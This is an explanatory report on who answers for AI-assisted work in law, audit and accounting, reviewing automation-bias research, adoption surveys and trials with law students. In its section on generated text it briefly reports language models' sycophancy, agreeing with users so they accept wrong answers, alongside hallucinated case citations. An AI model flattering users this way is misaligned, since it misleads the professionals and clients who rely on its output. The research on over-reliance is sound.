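# Human accountability and over-reliance on AI tools in law, audit, accounting and consulting

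## What does it mean to be accountable for work done with an AI tool?

Lawyers, auditors, accountants and consultants use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to search for legal authorities, read contracts, test transactions and write first drafts of advice, but a person still puts their name to the result. Courts, regulators and professional bodies hold that person accountable, which means the person must explain the work and bear the consequences if it is wrong. This applies whether they wrote every line or made only a minor edit.

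Partners signed for the work of juniors long before computers, but they can't trace an AI tool's work back as far. A partner can ask a junior why he preferred one case to another and usually get an answer that at least partly reflects how he chose. An AI tool will also give reasons when asked, but they may not match the process that produced the draft.

### What the client pays for

Advice on tax or law is what economists call a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot easily judge its quality even after using it. A client who wins a lawsuit cannot tell whether the lawyer was good or the case was easy. An investor who reads a clean audit report sees the opinion but almost none of the testing behind it. Muldowney argues in an ethics column for CPA Australia, an accountants' professional body, that information has always been easy to get, and that clients pay for insight and for confidence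 that someone has thought about their particular situation.

The client cannot check a professional's judgement, so she has to be able to rely on the professional. In law and audit, one reason she can is the licence, because a professional body tested the holder and someone can take the licence away. The other is the signature, which ties a piece of work to one person. Sign-off means that a named professional adopts the work and becomes answerable for it. Most consultants, by contrast, need no licence, and the client's protection is largely the contract and the firm's wish to win more work.

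Suppose a client asks a tax adviser whether to split a family company in two. The adviser gives the client's papers to an AI tool, which drafts a memo in a few minutes. The draft contains 40 claims that somebody could check against a source, such as statutory thresholds, filing dates, court holdings and figures from the company's accounts. She reads it, softens two paragraphs and signs it without knowing whether any of the claims is wrong.

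### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the memo gives the wrong filing date and the client pays a penalty. Asking who is responsible for the penalty can mean at least four things.

If an AI tool puts the wrong date in a memo, the adviser does not correct it and the client acts on it, all three are causally responsible for the result. Causal responsibility does not by itself imply blame, since a blocked drain can be responsible for a flood. Role responsibility concerns whose job the matter was. Here it was the adviser's, because the client engaged her, and it would have been hers even if a colleague had finished the memo while she was on holiday. Accountability means that somebody has to explain what happened to the client, and perhaps to a regulator or a judge, and accept the consequences. Those may include liability, which is a legal duty to compensate or be penalised for harm.

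And then there is blame. Whether the adviser deserves it depends on what she knew, what she could have found out and how much care she took. If she signed without reading, most people would blame her. If the date looked right, and she had checked the tool's dates in twenty earlier memos without finding a mistake, the case against her is much weaker, even though her role and her duty to answer are exactly the same. (Where nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.)

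A signature establishes who must answer for the work and usually confirms who holds the role. It doesn't establish what caused a mistake, and it only partly determines who is to blame. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reviews New York's court rules and guidance on AI, including a model rule that individual judges have been able to adopt since June 2026. Under that rule, anyone who files an AI-assisted document must review it carefully and ensure that it contains no fabricated material, and their signature certifies that they reviewed it. A lawyer who signs without reviewing the document has therefore made a false statement and deserves blame for that, even if every citation is sound. If she reviewed it carefully but missed an invented case, she told the truth about the review, though the court may still sanction her.

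The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, holds both the audit firm and the engagement partner who leads the audit fully responsible for audit quality, even when they use AI.

The rules on accountability are more settled than professionals' views of it. In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), 47% of respondents said that final responsibility for an error in AI-assisted work lies with the individual professional. Thomson Reuters calls this answer "unambiguous", although fewer than half of respondents gave it, and the figure doesn't show which sense of responsibility they had in mind.

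### What the signer sees of each kind of tool

Scoring and prediction models take facts about an item and return a number or a flag. In an audit, such a model may flag a ledger entry as unusual or estimate how much a company should set aside for a future cost. The auditor sees the flag or the estimate, but usually not how the model weighed the facts, and she has little reason to look at the thousands of entries it did not flag.

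In a lawsuit with 100,000 emails, a document review tool selects those likely to be relevant to the other side's request. Williams explains that lawyers can measure how well the tool did because the set of emails is fixed. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the tool found, and precision is the share of its selections that are relevant. If 2,000 of the emails are relevant and the tool selects 2,500, of which 1,600 are relevant, recall is 1,600/2,000, or 80%, and precision is 1,600/2,500, or 64%. The lawyer never opens most of the rejected emails, but she can review a random sample of them to estimate how many relevant ones the tool missed.

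The tax adviser used a generative assistant, which writes new text in answer to a request. These assistants run on large language models, which developers train on very large collections of text. She sees fluent, finished prose, often with links to sources, but she cannot see which sources the tool passed over, or which sentences rest on a source and which on patterns from training. Recall has no meaning for her memo because there is no fixed set of statements it could have included. Williams concludes that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document. That goes a little far, because a firm can run a tool on many test questions and count the mistakes, and Williams wants researchers to do more of this testing. But the tool's error rate will not show the adviser which claims in her memo are wrong.

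Agents carry out several steps towards a goal without an instruction for each step. The Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes how they work. A language model, called the "orchestrator", interprets the goal and plans the work. It combines the output of other components, such as search engines and calculators, and may repeat the process. The "human in the loop", meaning a person who directs, authorises or reviews the system while it runs, may see only the initial goal, a few points at which the system stops for approval, and the result. Between those points, the orchestrator may attribute to a component a conclusion that the component did not produce, or lose part of the original instruction when it compresses its notes to save space. Many agents keep a log that a reviewer could use to follow the steps, but this would take up some of the time the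 agent saved. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) quotes an American lawyer who said agentic AI "removes oversight a step too far", and who would rather prompt a tool and review its output.

### Relying on a tool too much, too little or appropriately

Researchers who study how people work with automation distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is acting on the tool's output. Williams observes that the legal duties concern reliance, because law regulates conduct rather than attitudes.

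| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The tendency to give too much weight to an automated tool's output and too little to contrary evidence | An auditor's own stock count disagrees with the software's figure, and she assumes that she miscounted. |
| Over-reliance | Acting on a tool's output when it is wrong | A lawyer advises a client to sue on the strength of a time limit that the tool got wrong. |
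| Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion | Rejecting a tool's output when it is right | An audit manager dismisses a correct warning about a duplicate payment because last month's warnings were false. |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, judged output by output | A lawyer keeps nine sound citations and strikes out the tenth, which misstates what the court held. |
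| Calibration | The match between a user's confidence in a tool and how well the tool performs on the task at hand | A lawyer is more confident in a tool's contract summaries than in its case research, and the tool is in fact better at summaries. |
| Opacity | The condition in which a user cannot tell how a tool reached its output | An auditor receives an estimate of bad debts and cannot tell which customers' records drove it. |
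| Hallucination | Content that a generative AI system invents and presents as fact | The tool supplies a name and date for a case that no court ever heard. |
| Error of commission | A mistake present in the output, which the user accepts | A brief misquotes a statute, and the partner signs it. |
| Error of omission | Something the output should contain but does not, which the user fails to notice | A brief leaves out the appeal decision that governs the point, and the partner signs it. |

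Automation bias is a tendency in a person, while over-reliance happens on a particular occasion. Even a careful lawyer without that tendency will sometimes over-rely on an AI tool if an error in its output is hidden well enough.

Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing both how often the user accepts correct output and how often she catches incorrect output. A partner who signs every draft unread accepts all the correct work but catches no mistakes, while one who discards every draft catches every mistake but gets no benefit from the tool.

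Errors of omission are harder for a reviewer to catch than errors of commission, because there is nothing on the page to check against the source. Williams argues that the only way to find what is missing is to redo the work, so reviewing the output cannot discharge the lawyer's duty "even in principle". The argument has most force for juniors and for anyone working outside their specialism, since an experienced lawyer will sometimes know the field well enough to notice that the leading case is absent. Even so, the problem arises in practice. A New York judge has complained of AI-generated filings that ignore controlling decisions of the state's own appellate courts.

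Some mistakes do not fit these terms. The Financial Reporting Council describes an auditor who uses a tool to find and summarise the leases in a set of contracts. The tool does this correctly and completely, but the auditor takes the result for a summary of the whole contracts, looks no further, and so may miss other obligations for which the company should have made provision in its accounts.

### How many professionals use these tools

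Published figures range from 18% to 94%, depending on who ran the survey, whom they surveyed and what they asked. Many of the figures come from companies that sell the tools. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026), a round-up for law firms, draws on surveys by three legal technology companies, Clio, Thomson Reuters and 8am.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of all American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share reached 50–60%. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those users, 63% used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, and 30% used Westlaw or CoCounsel,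 which Thomson Reuters builds for lawyers. Neither the Census Bureau nor the State Bar sells AI products. New York's court system tells its own judges and staff that general-purpose tools are not suitable for legal research.

Vendors' figures are mostly higher. The 94% comes from LexisNexis' *Scaling up* (2026), a survey of 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom. Of these, 34% used AI daily, 10% called themselves dependent on it and 52% worried about becoming too reliant. LexisNexis and Bloomberg Law both sell legal research and AI tools. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that the software company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in autumn 2025 and found that nearly 70% used generative AI,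 more than double the share a year earlier.

Thomson Reuters ran two surveys across several professions. In the Thomson Reuters Institute survey of late 2025, 40% of 1,514 respondents said that their organisation used generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier, and 15% said that it used agents. The true shares are probably lower, because the institute sampled from the company's own lists and kept only people familiar with AI. In the spring 2026 survey behind the *Future of Professionals* report, 74% said they used AI several times a week. Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026), which gives the sample as 1,816 people in 62 countries, says that some of the findings closely match the way the company markets CoCounsel. In the same survey, 34% used tools that their organisation had not approved, in ways it could not see, so their firms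 may have to answer for work without knowing how anyone produced it.

There is less data on accountants and auditors. *AI in Practice* (2026), from the Virginia Society of Certified Public Accountants (VSCPA), reports that 61% of respondents were actively using AI in some way, which includes letting staff experiment, and that 1% had fully integrated it into their core work, but only 144 of 8,875 members (1.6%) replied. The Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* gives no percentages but lists current and potential uses in audit, such as matching documents to samples, summarising minutes and classifying contracts. *Will 2026 be AI's year?* (2026), from the English chartered accountants' institute (ICAEW), reports a significant rise in agents during 2025, partly because vendors are adding them to accounting and audit software, so accountants may end up using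 agents they did not seek out.

Most lawyers in the places surveyed probably now use AI for some of their work. AI use also seems common among accountants, though it is harder to estimate. Using AI agents still seems to be a minority practice. These surveys barely cover management consultants, except as part of the Census category of professional services.

### The adviser's signature

Memos like the tax adviser's are now common. Among the legal professionals in the Thomson Reuters Institute survey who used generative AI, 59% used it to draft briefs or memos. The adviser can check some of her memo's 40 claims, or all of them if the client will pay for the hours. But she cannot see how the tool arrived at them, and the memo may omit a claim it should include. Her signature makes her answerable for the whole memo. Can she take responsibility for it in any fuller sense than having agreed in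 advance to accept the punishment? If so, how much must she check, and how much must she understand about the tool, before she signs?

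## Why do people accept wrong answers from automated tools?

The tax adviser may miss a wrong claim in her memo partly because most of its 40 claims are probably right. People tend to check a machine less when they keep finding it correct. Psychologists were studying this tendency in pilots long before chatbots could write tax memos.

### Attention and the reliable machine

Air crashes continued after autopilots were introduced, and *Black Box Warning*, a medical paper on language models, attributes this partly to complacent crews and partly to imperfect automated guidance that impaired their decisions. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, described automation bias as a mental shortcut in which the machine's cues replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot who waits for the warning light instead of scanning her instruments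 will miss a fault that does not trigger it, and may shut down a healthy engine when the light comes on by mistake.

Other researchers studied complacency, in which people monitoring a machine check it too rarely. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both sets of studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and traced both problems to how people allocate attention.

Suppose a pilot has to fly by hand, talk to the control tower and monitor an automated fuel system. The fuel system almost always works without her, but nobody else will do the flying or talking, so she gives those tasks her attention. Nothing goes wrong, so she learns to check the fuel gauge even less. When the system fails, she may not look at the gauge, which is complacency. Or she may look, see a reading that conflicts with the system's message and give it too little weight, which is automation bias. Parasuraman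 and Manzey found complacency where manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

On this account, the pilot's attention is in the right place on nearly every flight, so she isn't being lazy when she misses one of the machine's rare failures. According to slides from NASA, automating more of a task increases both the benefit when the machine works and the trouble when it fails.

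The attention account predicts that automation bias is worst when people are busy, but researchers have also found it in people with only one task to do. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the difficulty of verifying some output may be one reason. Both explanations fit the tax adviser, who has other clients and would have to read the case to check what a court held.

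### Doctors and decision aids

The next large body of evidence came from hospitals, where doctors use software that suggests diagnoses and warns about prescriptions. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

In 2012, Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of studies on automation bias. They proposed counting the bias strictly, only when a clinician first reaches the right answer alone and then changes it after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues report that the review found this in 6–11% of cases across several medical fields. The possible causes it covers include inexperience with the task, a heavy mental load, trust in the system and screen design. In theory, time pressure also contributes, since it adds to the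 mental load. PSQH's patient safety article *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites the same review as evidence that people who are confident in their own decision are less prone to the bias. Rosbach and colleagues caution that researchers still disagree about whether these causes operate consistently, and in which settings.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes two further conditions. Clinicians are least likely to catch an error at the end of a shift, and automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine reports a case as normal. For an auditor, the equivalent of a normal case is a ledger entry that the software did not flag.

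The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms while looking at suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were affected much less, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

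Rosbach and colleagues found a much milder effect in pathology. They asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the participants judged the same images again with a working AI system's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing.

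On average, the tool brought estimates two or three percentage points closer to the truth. But in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), someone who had been right without the tool changed to a wrong answer that matched the tool's. The opposite change, from wrong to right, happened 29 times. The 7% understates how often people gave way when the tool was wrong, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the tool was right. However, nobody repeated the task without the tool, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation between two estimates made two weeks apart.

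There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown increased the average distance from the truth in those cases from 19 to 28 percentage points. Across all the images, people moved further towards the tool's figure when they were short of time. More experienced participants relied on the tool less. People who had felt sure of their unaided estimate relied on it slightly less, while those who felt sure of the answer they gave with the tool relied on it more.

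### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Chatbot answers are closer to a memo than warning lights or percentage estimates are. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint from the Wharton business school, reports three experiments in which a total of 1,372 participants could consult a chatbot while they solved problems. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their predictions and methods in advance.

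Each participant answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. Participants could use it as much as they liked or ignore it.

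People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 compared with working alone (the abstract gives the loss as 15).

Those averages include questions on which a participant never opened the chatbot. Participants opened it on 54.4% of the questions where it was accurate and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. When they opened it, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. They therefore adopted a wrong answer from the chatbot on about 42% of all the questions where it was wrong.

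Even the 42% overstates the harm, because it includes anyone who would have written "10 cents" without the chatbot. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the obvious one, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, presumably often by giving that same answer. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, although about half of its answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Confidence did not fall reliably among those who had received more of the wrong answers. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every question, people were just as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. A professional's own sense of certainty would therefore be only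 a weak guide to what she should check in this situation, since more confident answers were only somewhat more likely to be correct.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task, such as a sum, but keeps thinking about the problem. Across the three experiments, when people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but were still wrong 7.1% of the time. The experiments record people's answers but cannot show how hard they thought first, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing looks the same in the data as someone who copied the answer.

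In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds to answer each question. In the third, some of the 450 participants were paid 20 cents and entered in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the second experiment, the two chatbot columns include only people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

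| Condition | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Experiment 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy in every condition. People who had opened the chatbot followed a wrong answer about as often with the timer (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but the timer left them less able to replace that answer with the right one. Under time pressure, the people who did best were those who used the chatbot when it was right, which may be why people in busy offices would like such a tool.

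Incentives and feedback improved appropriate reliance. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, up from 20.0%, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. But the harm from wrong chatbot answers, measured against how people did alone, did not shrink. It was 19 points with incentives and feedback and 12 without, though the baselines are rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot. People who learned after every question whether they had been right still adopted more than half of the wrong answers they saw. Lawyers and tax advisers seldom get feedback that fast, and an adviser may not learn about a wrong filing date until a year later, if at all.

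People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow wrong answers. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a short intelligence test, were better at resisting a faulty chatbot's answers.

### The effort of correcting a mistake, and the knowledge

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025, *Bias in the Loop*). The report says participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. The experiment's results are more mixed than this summary suggests.

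In one study, online workers checked figures against tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, a task similar to an auditor's work on a sustainability statement. The researchers had written the figures but presented them as the AI's. The workers marked each figure correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect. This extra step made them accept more wrong figures, but also reject fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher (68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to mark the figures).

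Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about AI beforehand, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also struck out more correct figures. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found something similar when 295 people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones with guidance that was right half the time. Among people who believed the guidance came from AI, those with a more positive attitude to AI did worse, while trust in humans made no difference among people who believed it came from humans.

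Beck and colleagues' results are not enough reason for firms to hire sceptics, because four of the seven figures they used to score workers were wrong. Suspicion helps when most figures are wrong, but with a tool that makes one error in every 50 claims, most of what equally suspicious workers rejected would be correct.

The workers caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Offering a 75p bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or, as Beck and colleagues suggest, the workers may already have been doing their best. Some people accept a wrong answer because they have stopped paying attention, but others are paying attention and don't know enough to see that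 it is wrong, so more effort would not help them much.

Beck and colleagues also expected first impressions to matter, but workers treated the later figures the same way whether the first three were all correct or all wrong. This result counts slightly against the attention account, in which a good record makes people careless, though three examples may be too few to build a habit.

### What generated text adds

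A memo generated by a language model looks like a finished piece of thinking, unlike a warning light or a score from a model. When a junior drafts a memo, the partner can often tell where he struggled because a paragraph rambles or a footnote is missing. A language model can write an invented holding as smoothly as a real one, so the partner loses a cue she may have used for years without noticing.

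The tool's range also matters. Shaw points out in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that a human expert knows one field and is not always available. The expert also hesitates, qualifies answers and sometimes admits to not knowing, which prompts the client to weigh the advice. A chatbot gives a plausible answer on almost any subject at any hour, with "few markers of doubt", and rarely indicates that a question is outside its area. If a tax adviser asks a colleague in her department about employment law, the colleague will probably tell her to ask someone else, whereas a chatbot will usually answer. Some assistants do hedge, but this helps her only if they hedge the claims that are wrong.

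Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users and please them, may also lead people to accept wrong answers. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw's view that sycophancy helps people slip into surrender without realising it. An adviser who asks a chatbot to confirm that a client qualifies for a relief may get the answer she wants.

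There is little evidence that fluent prose in particular makes people more credulous, though the idea is plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a reasonable concern that none of the studies it identified tested directly. Shaw and Nave did not test it either, since they never compared a confident chatbot with a hesitant one. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. But radiologists showed the same bias when a tool gave them only a category, so it remains unclear how much the prose adds.

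### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice from automated tools. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants made an identification themselves, then saw an AI system's recommendation. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, but they did not seem any readier to follow good advice.

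The pathologists behaved in a similar way and seldom crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed humans overall. This kind of under-reliance is hard to see in a law firm. A court may sanction a lawyer who cites an invented case, but nobody will sanction her for spending three hours on research that confirms what the tool already told her, even though the client may pay for that time.

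The order of events may partly explain why people are too stubborn in some experiments and too trusting in others. The cadets and the pathologists had committed to an answer before they saw the tool's, so changing it meant admitting a mistake. The radiologists and the emissions workers saw the suggestion while they were making up their minds, and Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before they had thought about the question. None of these studies tested the effect of order directly, and the tasks differ in many other ways. If this explanation is right, an adviser who asks for a draft before she has formed a view of the problem is more likely to accept a wrong answer than one who forms a view first.

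### When it is rational to defer

Following a better-informed source is often sensible, and Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is not inherently irrational. Deferring to a statistically superior system can even be the best policy.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the adviser's tool is right about 98% of claims and that the adviser, working from memory, would be right about 90%. Suppose also that each claim is either true or false, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. Then the tool is right and she is wrong on 9.8% of claims (0.98 × 0.10), and she is right and the tool is wrong on 1.8% (0.02 × 0.90). Their answers therefore differ on 11.6% of claims, or four or five of the 40 in the memo, and the tool is right in 84% of those cases. If she cannot look anything up, she should go with the tool even when she disagrees with it.

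A 2% error rate adds up over a whole memo. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 claims is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Nine-tenths of the errors fall among the four or five claims on which the adviser and the tool disagree, so she could find most of them by checking only those claims. But she needs a view of her own to know where she disagrees. If she starts from the draft and finds it persuasive, all 40 claims look equally sound. Deferring to the tool may be the right choice for each claim, but it removes her best way of finding the errors in the memo.

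She doesn't know that the tool is right 98% of the time, either. In the earlier example, she had checked its dates in twenty memos and found no mistakes. A tool that got the date wrong in one memo out of ten would still have a 12% chance of producing that record. People seem to relax long before they have even that much evidence. PSQH cites research suggesting that they become less likely to question a system once they think it is reliable at least 70% of the time. In a memo of 40 claims, that could mean up to twelve mistakes on average.

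It may also be rational for an adviser to defer to a tool even when this is bad for the client, because she saves an hour by not checking a filing date and the client pays the penalty if it is wrong. When a whole profession defers, errors can also become harder to notice. Research that Beck and colleagues cite found that people who review a machine's suggestions tend to make systematic errors, while people working alone err more randomly. If a thousand advisers misremember a filing date, they will do so in different ways and some will notice when they compare notes, but if they all use the same tool, they may all give their clients the same wrong date.

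### Puzzles and professionals

Most participants in the larger experiments were lay people doing short tasks. Beck and colleagues paid their workers £1.95 for the job. Shaw and Nave recruited participants through a university laboratory and an online platform, and none of them risked losing a client or a licence. Shaw told Dolan that the experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. The tools in these experiments were also wrong far more often than a professional would tolerate for long.

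*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who had no stake in the work and an interest in finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their field. The three that found bias among experts doing their real kind of work found much weaker evidence of it. Some of the automation bias that psychologists have measured may therefore come from participants' indifference to the task.

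The pathologists' 7% fits this interpretation, but the mammogram experiment does not. Those radiologists were working in their own specialty, yet even the very experienced ones got more than half of the ratings wrong when given a wrong suggestion.

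## What do experiments with lawyers and law students show?

The researchers who tested the radiologists knew which suggestions were wrong, so they could count how often a doctor accepted one. In the main experiments in law, people instead complete a legal task with an AI tool, and researchers mark the result for quality and speed. This shows whether the tool helps overall, but someone who over-relies on it can still get a good mark. Suppose two of the 40 claims in the tax adviser's memo are wrong, and she corrects one, misses the other and leaves the 38 sound claims alone. Then 39 of her 40 claims are correct, even though she accepted half of the wrong ones.

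Most participants have been law students. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, co-authored three of the main trials. In the American Arbitration Association interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, he says that students near the end of their degree are pretty good proxies for law-firm associates in their first or second year. He would like to test experienced lawyers but has not found the money to pay about 100 of them for three hours' work.

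### Faster work, and later better work

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, report what they call the first randomised controlled trial of AI help with legal analysis. Fifty-nine law students did realistic drafting tasks with or without OpenAI's GPT-4, and the graders did not know who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. The trial measured time and quality but did not measure how often students accepted something false.

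Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested an older tool that Thomson Reuters' legal editors already used. They asked 206 law students to read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answer questions about them. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some saw the complaint with words shaded according to how much they had influenced the summary, and the rest saw both or neither. Shading alone cut the time by 30% without any loss of quality. Summaries alone made no difference, and combining them with shading saved less time than shading alone.

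Nielsen and colleagues also asked students whether the plaintiff should win, because a tool that changed their answers would be distorting their judgement. But they used only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had both rated fit to publish, so they left out the summaries on which students might have over-relied. Of the 100 available complaints, 58 met that standard. They acknowledge that the effect of a tool's mistakes needs separate study.

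Newer tools improved quality as well as speed. In autumn 2024, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues compared two of them on six legal tasks (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2026). Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, uses retrieval-augmented generation, searching a database of legal sources and passing the results to a language model to write from. OpenAI's o1-preview had no such database but worked through a problem in steps before answering. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, 127 students took part.

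Work done with AI was considerably better in four of the six tasks, according to the Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), a magazine of the other law school involved. The gains were mostly in litigation tasks, and neither tool improved the one contract that students drafted. Students who used AI wrote more clearly and organised their work better, and o1-preview also deepened their analysis. Accuracy improved less. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that Vincent had a mixed effect on accuracy, and that o1-preview raised it only when students analysed a single document they had been given.

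| | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved, in five of the six tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% | – |
| Gain in productivity, in the same tasks | 38–115% | 34–140% | – |
| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 3 | 11 | 4 |

The productivity figures come from the 2025 working paper. The published version gives a range of 50–130% for the statistically significant gains. The productivity figures are too large to reflect speed alone. A student who needs 37% less time can finish 59% more tasks in an hour, so the rest of the gain presumably comes from better marks.

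vLex announced in its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that Vincent hallucinates "even less than human researchers". The claim rests on three hallucinations for Vincent and four for human researchers, a difference small enough for one student's errors to reverse. Schwarcz and colleagues' working paper more cautiously describes the two counts as roughly the same. The gap between o1-preview and the others is more convincing, though the counts are still small.

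These counts come closer to measuring over-reliance than anything else in the trial. If the 11 hallucinations came from o1-preview, students handed in its invented material 11 times. But the count leaves out inventions that students noticed and deleted, so it can't be used to work out what share they caught.

### The Minnesota trial

Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz (2026), all law professors at Minnesota, predicted in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* that students who used AI to make sense of unfamiliar law would reason less well once they lost access to it. They preregistered this prediction and tested it in autumn 2025 on about 100 second- and third-year law students, who earned more if they did well. The tool was Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, which Google has since superseded.

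According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the paper, all four tasks concerned servitudes on personal property. These are restrictions that bind later owners of a movable object.

| Task | Time limit | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read five sources and write a memo that combines them into one statement of the law | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
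| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the law to a client's situation in a second memo, with the first memo to hand | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

For the first task, the researchers told students in the AI group to upload the sources to Gemini, ask it to synthesize the rule, read the sources to check the answer, and ask about anything unclear. Schwarcz wanted them to use Gemini the way a junior lawyer should use a commercial research tool.

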